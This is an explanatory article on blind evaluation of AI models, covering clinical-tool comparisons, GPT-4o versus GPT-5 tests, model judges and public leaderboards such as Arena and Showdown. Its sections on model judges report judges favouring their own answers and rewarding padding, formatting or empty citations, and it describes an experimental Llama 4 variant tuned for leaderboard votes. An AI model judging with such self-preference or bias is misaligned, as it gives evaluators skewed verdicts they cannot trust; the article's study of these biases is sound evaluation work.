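Showing the citations increased OpenEvidence's lead from 24.7 to 35.7 on accuracy and from 26.2 to 59.7 on ease of verification. Its citations may be better. Because doctors may also have recognised the tool from its citations, Feng and colleagues treated the text-only results as the main ones.

OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, even though no citations were on the screen. Some answers name a guideline in the text, so the doctors had something to judge. But one overall impression may also have influenced all five ratings, so they are not necessarily independent evidence for the result.

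About half of the doctors already had an OpenEvidence account. These doctors gave OpenEvidence a lead of 33.8 on accuracy, compared with 22.6 from the others. Habit, or recognition of a familiar style, could therefore account for part of the lead but probably not most of it. The study reports no guess check, which could have helped to separate habit from recognition.

Doctors often disagreed with each other. When two of them judged the same pair, their marks were within one step on the five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% for random marks. Feng and colleagues allowed for repeated judgements of the same question, and also ran a version that allowed for several judgements by the same doctor. The margin of error for OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was about 6 points either way in both analyses, so the lead didn't come from a few enthusiastic doctors.

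The other systems' figures did change in that second version. Claude's win difference on accuracy fell from −1.5 to −7.5, probably because the two versions weight the pairings differently. The software had picked OpenEvidence more often than the others, and the main analysis corrected for this. If every pairing has equal weight, the four win differences must add up to zero, because one system's win is another's loss. They add up to zero in the main analysis but to −10.4 in the second version.

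The three general models also judged the same pairs, with names hidden and minimal reasoning. They mostly agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but gave more extreme verdicts and ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with the doctors' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they put half of the pairs of models in the same order. Averaged across the dimensions, Gemini scored 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. A panel combining all three scored −0.067, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

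With only four systems, swapping two adjacent ranks changes tau by a third. The doctors rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that reversed them on that measure wasn't clearly wrong. GPT-5.5's preference for itself is a more serious problem.

### The maker's part, and a study with the opposite result

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they published the questions, answers and votes for others to check. But of the 12,000 doctors the company emailed, only 149 (1.2%) completed the test. Its active users were more likely to finish than the others (1.6% against 1.0%). If the invitations named the company, the doctors could also have guessed that its product was one of the four.

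The study compared systems rather than their underlying models, so its results don't show that OpenEvidence has a better model. OpenEvidence is a finished product for doctors, while the general models received each question through an API with web search and very little clinical instruction. Feng and colleagues accept that better prompts might have improved the general models' answers.

All the main questions also came from OpenEvidence's users. The researchers repeated the comparison with 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's public test. OpenEvidence still came first on all five dimensions, but its lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1.

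Four days before the first invitations went out, *Nature Medicine* had published a study by Vishwanath and colleagues with the opposite result. The study's *Peer Review File* describes a blinded test with 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT system at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Twelve doctors scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 4. The general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and the clinical tool OpenEvidence averaged 3.24. All twelve doctors rated the general models above the clinical tools.

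OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. A reviewer had suggested making the answers similar in length or format, but Vishwanath and colleagues declined because layout and wordiness are part of what a clinician gets from each product. That is reasonable when comparing products. Feng and colleagues showed every answer in the same clean format, which may have removed one of OpenEvidence's disadvantages.

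Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction. The company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system for a competing in-house tool and been refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

The two studies differed in their questions, doctors, model versions, formatting and method of judging, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. The questions are a plausible cause. A doctor who uses both kinds of tool told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each product's log will mostly contain questions its users think it handles well. A study could test how much this matters by taking half of its questions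 from each log and having the same doctors judge the answers to all of them.

### Two blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold. The company brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day later. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat, visitors voted on 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers and then learned which model they had preferred.

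Both models had the same system prompt, which asked for short answers without formatting. The developer explained that otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". The prompt strengthened the blinding but also suppressed part of what people were arguing about, so someone who missed GPT-4o's long, warm replies had little chance to vote for them.

A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because people choose whether to post and may be more likely to post when the result surprises them. Individual results were also noisy, since someone with no preference would get a split of 12 to 8 or wider about half the time.

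Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data, ran a more careful test. It paid 490 people to write their own prompts on personal subjects, such as sensitive advice or venting, and collected 850 conversations. The models answered in their usual styles under randomised labels. GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons, GPT-5 won 43%, and 9% were ties.

GPT-4o won by about 408 votes to 366, which is too small a lead to support Surge AI's claim of "a clear preference". Even if people liked both models equally, a lead at least this large, for either model, would appear in roughly one test in eight (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.13). If GPT-4o's true share of decided votes is about 53%, as observed here, a test would need around 2,700 decided votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

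The evaluators may also have recognised the models. GPT-4o often used emojis, and GPT-5 often ended with an offer that began "If you like, I can". Anyone who had followed the argument online could have spotted both patterns, and Surge AI doesn't report asking evaluators to guess which model wrote each response.

The two tests lean in opposite directions, but neither result is strong, and they used different prompts and different kinds of request. An organiser could test whether people missed GPT-4o's style by sending both models the same personal requests twice, with and without the prompt for short, plain answers. If GPT-4o led only without that prompt, its style would be the likely reason.

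## Choose who judges

A blinded vote follows the same steps whoever judges, but different judges notice different faults. An evaluator can ask ordinary users, experts in the subject, or a *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person.

Ordinary users can tell whether they find an answer clear and whether it does what they wanted. They are much less reliable on facts, and the online raters who checked assertive answers missed most of the errors. Experts should catch more, but they are harder to find and their time is expensive. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written papers on AI to compare drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. The lawyers and doctors in the earlier studies took about two minutes per pairwise comparison, so 500 comparisons would take about 17 hours of professional time.

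A model judge costs far less than a human one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) put the price of a verdict at $0.001 to $0.015, depending on the model, even when the judge sees each pair twice, so 500 verdicts would cost between $0.50 and $7.50. The saving is only worthwhile if the model's verdicts resemble those of suitable people.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who guess will still agree some of the time, so a raw percentage flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

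κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers from models A and B. Both choose A 40 times and both choose B 40 times, so they agree on 80% of the pairs. They disagree on the other 20, and each judge chooses A in 10 of those. Each judge therefore chose A half of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

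Now suppose both choose A 70 times and B 10 times, and their 20 disagreements are again split evenly. They still agree on 80%, but each chose A 80 times, so they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa falls to 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two judges both choose A on 94 of 100 pairs and disagree on the other six, with each choosing A on three of those, they agree on 94% of the pairs, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) used other measures for this reason in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. It is safest to publish the counts along with kappa.

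In Soumik's tests, the model judge that best matched people's preferences agreed with them on 71.0% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.549. Because the judge could choose A, B or a tie, chance agreement was about 36%.

### When judges agree and are wrong

High agreement between judges shows that they apply similar standards, but those standards may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, judge comparisons of literature reviews that experts had already judged. The two models agreed with each other 74.7% of the time on which draft was more useful overall, but Qwen agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86.1% of the time, so their verdicts were not just personal taste.

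The 60.6% figure slightly understates Qwen's agreement with the experts, because Qwen had to pick a winner and got only half credit whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts. But the scoring can't explain the largest disagreement, which was over drafts written by people. The experts ranked these first, ahead of all nine AI systems, while Qwen ranked them eighth.

This matters less when comparing only AI models. Without the human drafts, Qwen's published ranking of the nine AI systems differs from the experts' by only two swaps between adjacent systems. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up, and one of those systems was apparently the judge itself.

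On some narrower questions, the experts agreed with each other less than the two models did. For example, when asked which draft better supported its claims with citations, the experts agreed 55.6% of the time and the models agreed 74.7% of the time. The models' higher agreement doesn't prove that their judgments were more accurate.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and every wrong verdict is unanimous. In the comparison of clinical AI tools, a panel of three models matched the doctors' rankings less well than two of its members each did alone.

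### Length, order and citations

Presentation often sways model judges as it does people, and sometimes more strongly. Soumik showed five model judges 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown and the other in plain prose. Four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it an average of 57% of the time on the same pairs, though two people are too few to represent users in general.

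Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how a summary's length affects model judges. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had a program count the words and send each summary back until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won about 57%.

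Soumik used two tests to distinguish a preference for longer answers from a preference for more complete ones. In one, a model padded 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. In the other, a program cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The first score below is the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the original, so zero means no preference.

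| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | at least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

A judge that favoured longer answers would also do well on the cut answers, so both tests are needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both detected missing content, but Gemini rewarded padding while Claude slightly penalised it. These models are all old now, but the two tests are easy to repeat on a newer judge.

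When the summaries were about equally long and the judge had to pick a winner, Zarei and colleagues found that swapping their order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Soumik found almost no effect of order, but those pairs contained identical answers and the judges could call a tie. Order may therefore matter mainly when a judge has to choose between answers it can hardly tell apart. In Zarei and colleagues' study, allowing a tie and asking the judge to assess each criterion first reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The study did not test whether this also brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's.

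Citations can sway a judge even when they add nothing. Zhao, Wang and Chen took 200 answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources, and made a copy of each with source labels and similar decoration. The right verdict was always a tie, so an unbiased judge would almost never have chosen the decorated copy. GPT-5.5 chose it 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, so even the rates near 50% show bias.

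The source labels had more effect than the added length. But researchers who voted on scientific answers slightly preferred the one with fewer citations, so a model judge could reward a habit that specialists dislike.

When Zhao, Wang and Chen gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, the preference for citations disappeared. But the judges also began calling ties on pairs in which both human annotators had found the undecorated answer better because the other one left out a step in the reasoning. A two-stage method worked better: the judge model first rewrote both answers without their citations, noting any missing support, and then compared the rewritten versions. It picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of these pairs, though rewriting can change how certain an answer sounds.

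### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured it in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), using the 620 doctors' questions from the comparison of clinical AI tools. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing the models' names.

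To measure a model's bias toward its own answers, the researchers took the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model isn't counted as biased for ranking its own good answer highly when the others do too.

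All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94 places and the smaller of the two Qwen models by 0.32. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97 places. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges usually put it first as well, so a simple win rate would have overstated its bias.

Hiding the names evidently did not prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 questions with the names visible, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges probably respond to something in the text. A model whose standard for a good answer includes covering every exception will write such answers and also rank them higher. These recent judges, too, tended to favor longer answers, and a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

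An older study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), found that model names had a large effect on judgments. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models wrote blog posts on ten titles and judged them with no labels, true labels or false ones. False labels moved preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were correctly labelled, but only 18% of the time when they were labelled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels and 11% with true ones.

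The two studies measured different things. Saraf and colleagues found that the judges treated "Claude" as a good brand and "Gemini" as a bad one. Ansari and colleagues' measure would miss this effect, because if every judge moved Claude's answers up by one place, the gap between Claude and the other judges would stay the same. So the small change they found doesn't show that names are harmless. Saraf and colleagues used only 30 posts and models that are now outdated, but hiding names from a model judge is easy enough to do anyway.

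Some reported self-preference may only reflect a judge's inability to spot wrong answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge is most likely to endorse its own wrong answer on a question it finds hard, where it might endorse anyone's wrong answer. As a control, they reran four earlier studies and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of maths problems, the largest Qwen judge favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, which was 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. A small Llama judge favoured its own with a probability of 31%, but was no more likely to favour them than other models' wrong answers. Overall, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

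Roytburg and colleagues tested older models and do not deny that self-preference exists. Their objection also explains only part of the medical result. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answer in the middle on average, so it appears to overrate a poor answer and underrate a good one. That could explain the result for the Qwen models, whose answers came last, but not for GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did even though they were the second best.

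The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a company that made neither of the models being compared, since a judge related to one of them may not be neutral. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each model's rankings of its own answers.

### Where model judges match experts

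The best recent models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, such as importance and novelty, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, with correlations as low as 0.43 for a small Qwen model.

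These are correlations, so they would not reveal a judge that scored everything a point too high. A correlation of 0.57 is also modest, so it is an easier standard to meet. If the model's figure is its correlation with the average of the three experts, the fair comparison is a fourth expert's correlation with that same average. We would expect that to be about 0.67, because averaging removes some of the noise.

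Agreement was much closer in *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents investigate hacked computers and write reports. Security experts broke the task into 280 checkpoints, each stating what a report had to contain, and three model judges scored the reports against them. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten reports for each, the models' scores and one expert's had a weighted kappa of 0.94. Weighted kappa counts a near miss as partial agreement. The scores were within one point of each other for 98% of the checkpoints, which is less impressive on scales with only three or four steps.

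Wang and colleagues also found that no judge noticeably favoured its own company's models, probably because precise checkpoints leave less room for bias. General headings such as accuracy and completeness barely changed the medical judges' self-preference, which was 1.22 places with the headings and 1.26 without them.

Model judges did less well on legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges scored each step of the analysis for how fully it covered the court's own reasoning. The model judges' scores were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with the students' scores.

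Even so, the models and the students ranked the three prompts the same way. On a scale up to 5, the students gave averages of 3.95 for a prompt with little guidance, 4.22 for one based on the court's official guide and 4.45 for an expert's step-by-step instructions. The models gave 3.61, 4.00 and 4.13. Models and people can therefore agree only weakly about single answers and still produce the same overall ranking, although two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six.

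### Which judge for which task

The security reports and the legal analyses differ mainly in how much the judge had to decide. Checking whether a report names the malicious file takes far less judgment than scoring how fully an analysis covers a court's reasoning. Model judges suit tasks that experts can break down into concrete requirements in advance, especially when there are thousands of answers to mark. They can also screen a large field of models, with people judging the closest pairs.

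Experts are needed to judge answers when a bad one can look good, such as a literature review that covers the right papers but organises them poorly. They are also needed to write the checkpoints. When experts often disagree, a single expert's verdict is weak evidence, and finding a winner takes several experts or many more comparisons.

Ordinary users are the right judges of an answer's tone and clarity when they are its intended readers. An expert may think an explanation is unnecessary when a beginner needs it, and a model judge may give higher scores for formatting that readers don't care about. Experts can also check the facts first, with users then choosing between the answers that pass.

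### Check a model judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, a team should test it on a sample of its own comparisons. A reasonable start is to have two people judge 100 pairs blind. How often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the model. If the model agrees with them on 75 of the 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

The judging model should judge every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes, the pair counts as a tie. This rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on Soumik's ordinary conversations, but lowered it by 1.5 to 11 points on a set of trick questions where one answer was always clearly better, so a tie was always wrong. The rule is harmless for a win rate, because counting a tie as half a win for each side is the same as averaging the two orders.

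The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose people prefer model B on 55 of the 100 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 20. If 10 errors favour each model, they cancel out and B still gets 55 wins. If 16 favour A and 4 favour B, A gets 45 + 16 − 4 = 57 wins, and the wrong model comes out ahead. Agreement is 80% both times and kappa is about 0.60 and 0.61, so neither measure distinguishes the two cases. The team should therefore count how many errors favour each model, and check whether they also favour the longer answer or the one with more citations.

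To help find the cause, the team can plant a few pairs, each made up of an answer and an altered copy. It can pad some copies, shorten others and add empty citations to the rest, then see which versions the judge chooses.

If the judge's errors tend to favor one contestant, evaluators can use the sample to correct the result. In the example, the judge overstated A's share of wins by 12 points, so if it gives A 57% of 1,000 further pairs, the corrected estimate is 45%. The correction has a margin of error of about 8 points, which leaves the winner in doubt. A closer contest needs more pairs with human verdicts, and more verdicts from the judge can't replace them. Evaluators also have to repeat the check whenever the judge's version or prompt changes, or when a new contestant writes in a noticeably different style.

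## What public blind leaderboards teach

Public leaderboards run the same kind of blinded vote on a much larger scale. Strangers ask whatever they like and choose between answers from more than a hundred models. The best known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena. With so many votes, chance affects the results much less than in an office test. But voters can still favor answers for the wrong reasons, and the leaderboard can rank a version of a model that the public can't use.

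### From votes to a ranking

Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because they face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every contestant a strength and predicts results from the difference between two strengths:

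P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B, and σ turns their difference into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%. Software finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. A difference in strength of 0.575 corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, so the strengths of A, B and C could be 1.15, 0.575 and 0. A and C have never been compared, but the formula predicts that A would win 76% of the time, since σ(1.15) = 0.76. Leaderboards usually publish strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where one unit of strength is about 174 points. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model has a 64% chance of winning, and a gap of 10 points means it has a 51.4% chance.

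The prediction about A and C assumes that each model has one strength that holds against every opponent. If voters did compare the two and A won only 60 of 100 votes, no set of three strengths would fit all the results. The closest fit predicts 58% for A against B and for B against C, and 66% for A against C, so all three predictions would be wrong. This could happen if A were better at code and C at letters, a difference that a single ranking would not show.

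Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best rank in the range counts only rivals that are clearly ahead, meaning the low end of their margin of error is above the high end of this model's. Arena treats two models as tied when their ranges overlap.

The company also discards some votes before calculating scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 a limit on very common prompts removed about 10% of votes. Another filter, for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, such as "What is your name?", flags fewer than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 the company has dropped votes from people who seem to be choosing arbitrarily.

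### Adjusting for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group then running the site, set out to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control by adding terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b* + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄)

Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. Each *γ* (gamma) is a coefficient for how strongly that feature goes with winning. For length, *z* starts from

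(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that proportions matter and not the raw number of words. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients could be compared.

The software can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same models are compared many times, and the usually terser model sometimes writes the longer answer. If that model wins more often when its answer is longer, the length coefficient rises.

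The length coefficient was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold were between 0.019 and 0.031. Since σ(0.249) is 0.56, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer on the relative measure would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. If a model's answers are typically that much longer than its rival's, adjusting for length would reduce a 60% win rate to about 54%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, so length explained most of the apparent preference for lists.

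The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models shared sixth place, so small changes in score could produce large changes in rank. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every adjustment.

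By April 2025 the coefficients had hardly changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold. It also tested emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to label the tone. Emojis made almost no difference once the other features were in the formula, and a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029. One sample answer labelled "very negative" only tells the user, correctly, that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Adjusting for tone can therefore also adjust for whether a model corrects its users.

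Arena still publishes its text rankings both with and without style control. Style control seems to be the default, because in August 2025 the company announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where style affected votes differently. It has released its ranking software, so anyone with suitable data can try controlling for other features.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms, described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had started turning some ordinary chats with one model into blind comparisons, and found that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because it has no bearing on how good an answer is. Length and formatting are harder to correct for, since they can be part of a good answer.

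### Whether the adjustment removes bias or quality

Style control removes a bias if formatting sways voters independently of content, but it also removes credit for real quality if better models organise their answers better. For example, a model that works through a problem step by step may write more and also be right more often. LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start.

Style control can change a model's rank dramatically on the French site compar:IA, whose leaderboard applies it by default. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that on 27 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium 2508 went from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they already think GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, so their reaction isn't independent evidence that the adjusted order is right.

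The researchers also made their own adjustments, using an earlier release of the site's votes. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when they adjusted for formatting alone, and 43 when they added length and measures of language such as readability. With the full adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. Yet the adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, so a buyer's shortlist can change completely even when the ratings are similar overall.

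Varied vocabulary was one of the strongest predictors of winning in the French data. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied than its rival's had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text after the full adjustment. But precise technical terms also increase variety, so treating vocabulary as mere style could penalise a model for being specific.

Some of the study's smaller results suggest that readers reward useful formatting rather than fall for decoration. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text helped most with advice and summaries, and showed no clear benefit in translations, where it has little use. This evidence is limited because the researchers sorted requests by keywords and had only 2,451 votes on translations.

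However, the estimated effect of bold text was smaller in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 57%, compared with only about 52% after several exchanges. Voters may rely on bold text when they know little else about the two models, and pay less attention to it as they learn more. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

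Comparing the rankings with benchmarks didn't settle the question either. Across 38 models, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks the researchers tried, but none of the changes was clearly larger than chance could explain. The main comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, whose ranks had changed a lot.

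According to *What Wins a Vote?*, adding or removing formatting at random while keeping the content the same would show whether formatting itself affects votes. If votes stay the same, something else about well-formatted answers must explain why they win more often, and style control is removing quality from the scores. The reversed-length test with lawyers came close to this for length, but it also changed the documents' content.

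If adding headings to identical text won more votes, we still wouldn't know whether voters preferred it because headings look professional or because they help readers find what they need. A further test could measure whether people who read the version with headings answer questions about it faster or more accurately. Until someone runs such tests, the study's advice to publish both rankings is sensible.

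### Longer waits and more thinking

Scale AI's leaderboard, Showdown, collects votes from people in the middle of ordinary work. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users talk to a model of their choice and occasionally get an offer to compare its next answer with another model's. They can decline before seeing either answer, and the models' names stay hidden until they vote. Because the votes come from ordinary work, the questions are more natural than those of visitors who come to test models. Most people take part in only a few comparisons.

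Length had a large effect here too. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer, and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. The company suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something else could explain the pattern.

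Adjusting for loading time raises the same problem as adjusting for length. If a model's answer improves because it reasoned for longer, the adjustment attributes some of that improvement to the loading time instead of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking shared second place before any adjustment, and adjusting for loading time alone moved it to seventh.

This complicates a surprising result about GPT-5. In autumn 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* update ranked three reasoning efforts of that model among 22 entries:

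| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Rank with style control | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 |
| High | 21 | 20 |

Scale AI concluded that users like GPT-5 less as its reasoning effort increases, with or without an adjustment that marks down slow models. The unadjusted ranks support this only weakly, since low and medium effort tie and high effort is two places behind. Most of the gap appears after the adjustment.

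GPT-5's low overall position is harder to explain away. Scale AI paid people to write their own prompts for comparing GPT-5 with twelve other models. GPT-5 lost most of the decided votes against eleven of them, and won only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. But GPT-5 Chat, the version tuned for conversation, shared first place on the main leaderboard.

Missing formatting may be part of the reason. Two of OpenAI's other reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often left out formatting when Scale AI called them directly, and Showdown displayed their output unchanged. The same may have happened with GPT-5.

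The questions may also have left little room for extra reasoning to help. Only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts involved coding and 4.0% reasoning, and Scale AI rated most prompts as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education. On harder prompts, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it. Even honest votes on everyday questions could mislead someone choosing a model for difficult analysis.

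### The Llama 4 Maverick that people couldn't download

A blind vote can also compare every pair fairly and still rank a different version of a model from the one released. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it in second place, as 404 Media noted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

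The experimental version differed from the one Meta had released for download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

By 12 April, the released version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in strength, because many models on the board had nearly the same score. Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its second place got a model that voters liked noticeably less than the version that had ranked second.

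The voting worked as intended. The models' names were hidden, and voters presumably did prefer the experimental version's answers, but they couldn't tell which version of Maverick they were helping to promote. The experimental version fell when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so these probably accounted for some of its success.

Arena now often lists a model's settings along with its name. Claude Opus 5 appears separately with high and maximum effort, and the coding leaderboard marks entries that run in OpenAI's Codex harness. A buyer should check that the entry matches the setup they would use.

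### Testing many versions and publishing one

Three weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard gave large companies an unfair advantage. The researchers analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models, and counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main board between January and March 2025. Companies could test such variants under code names, see the scores, and make only the best one public.

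Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the board. They learned about the private testing when they asked why one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than they expected.

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average even if all the variants are equally good, and the size of this effect is easy to estimate. With *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is roughly

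347 / √*n* points

or about 11 points after 1,000 votes. The best of ten identical models will score 1.54 standard errors too high on average, which is 17 points. The best of 27 will score about 22 points too high. A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it can be worth several ranks where scores are close together.

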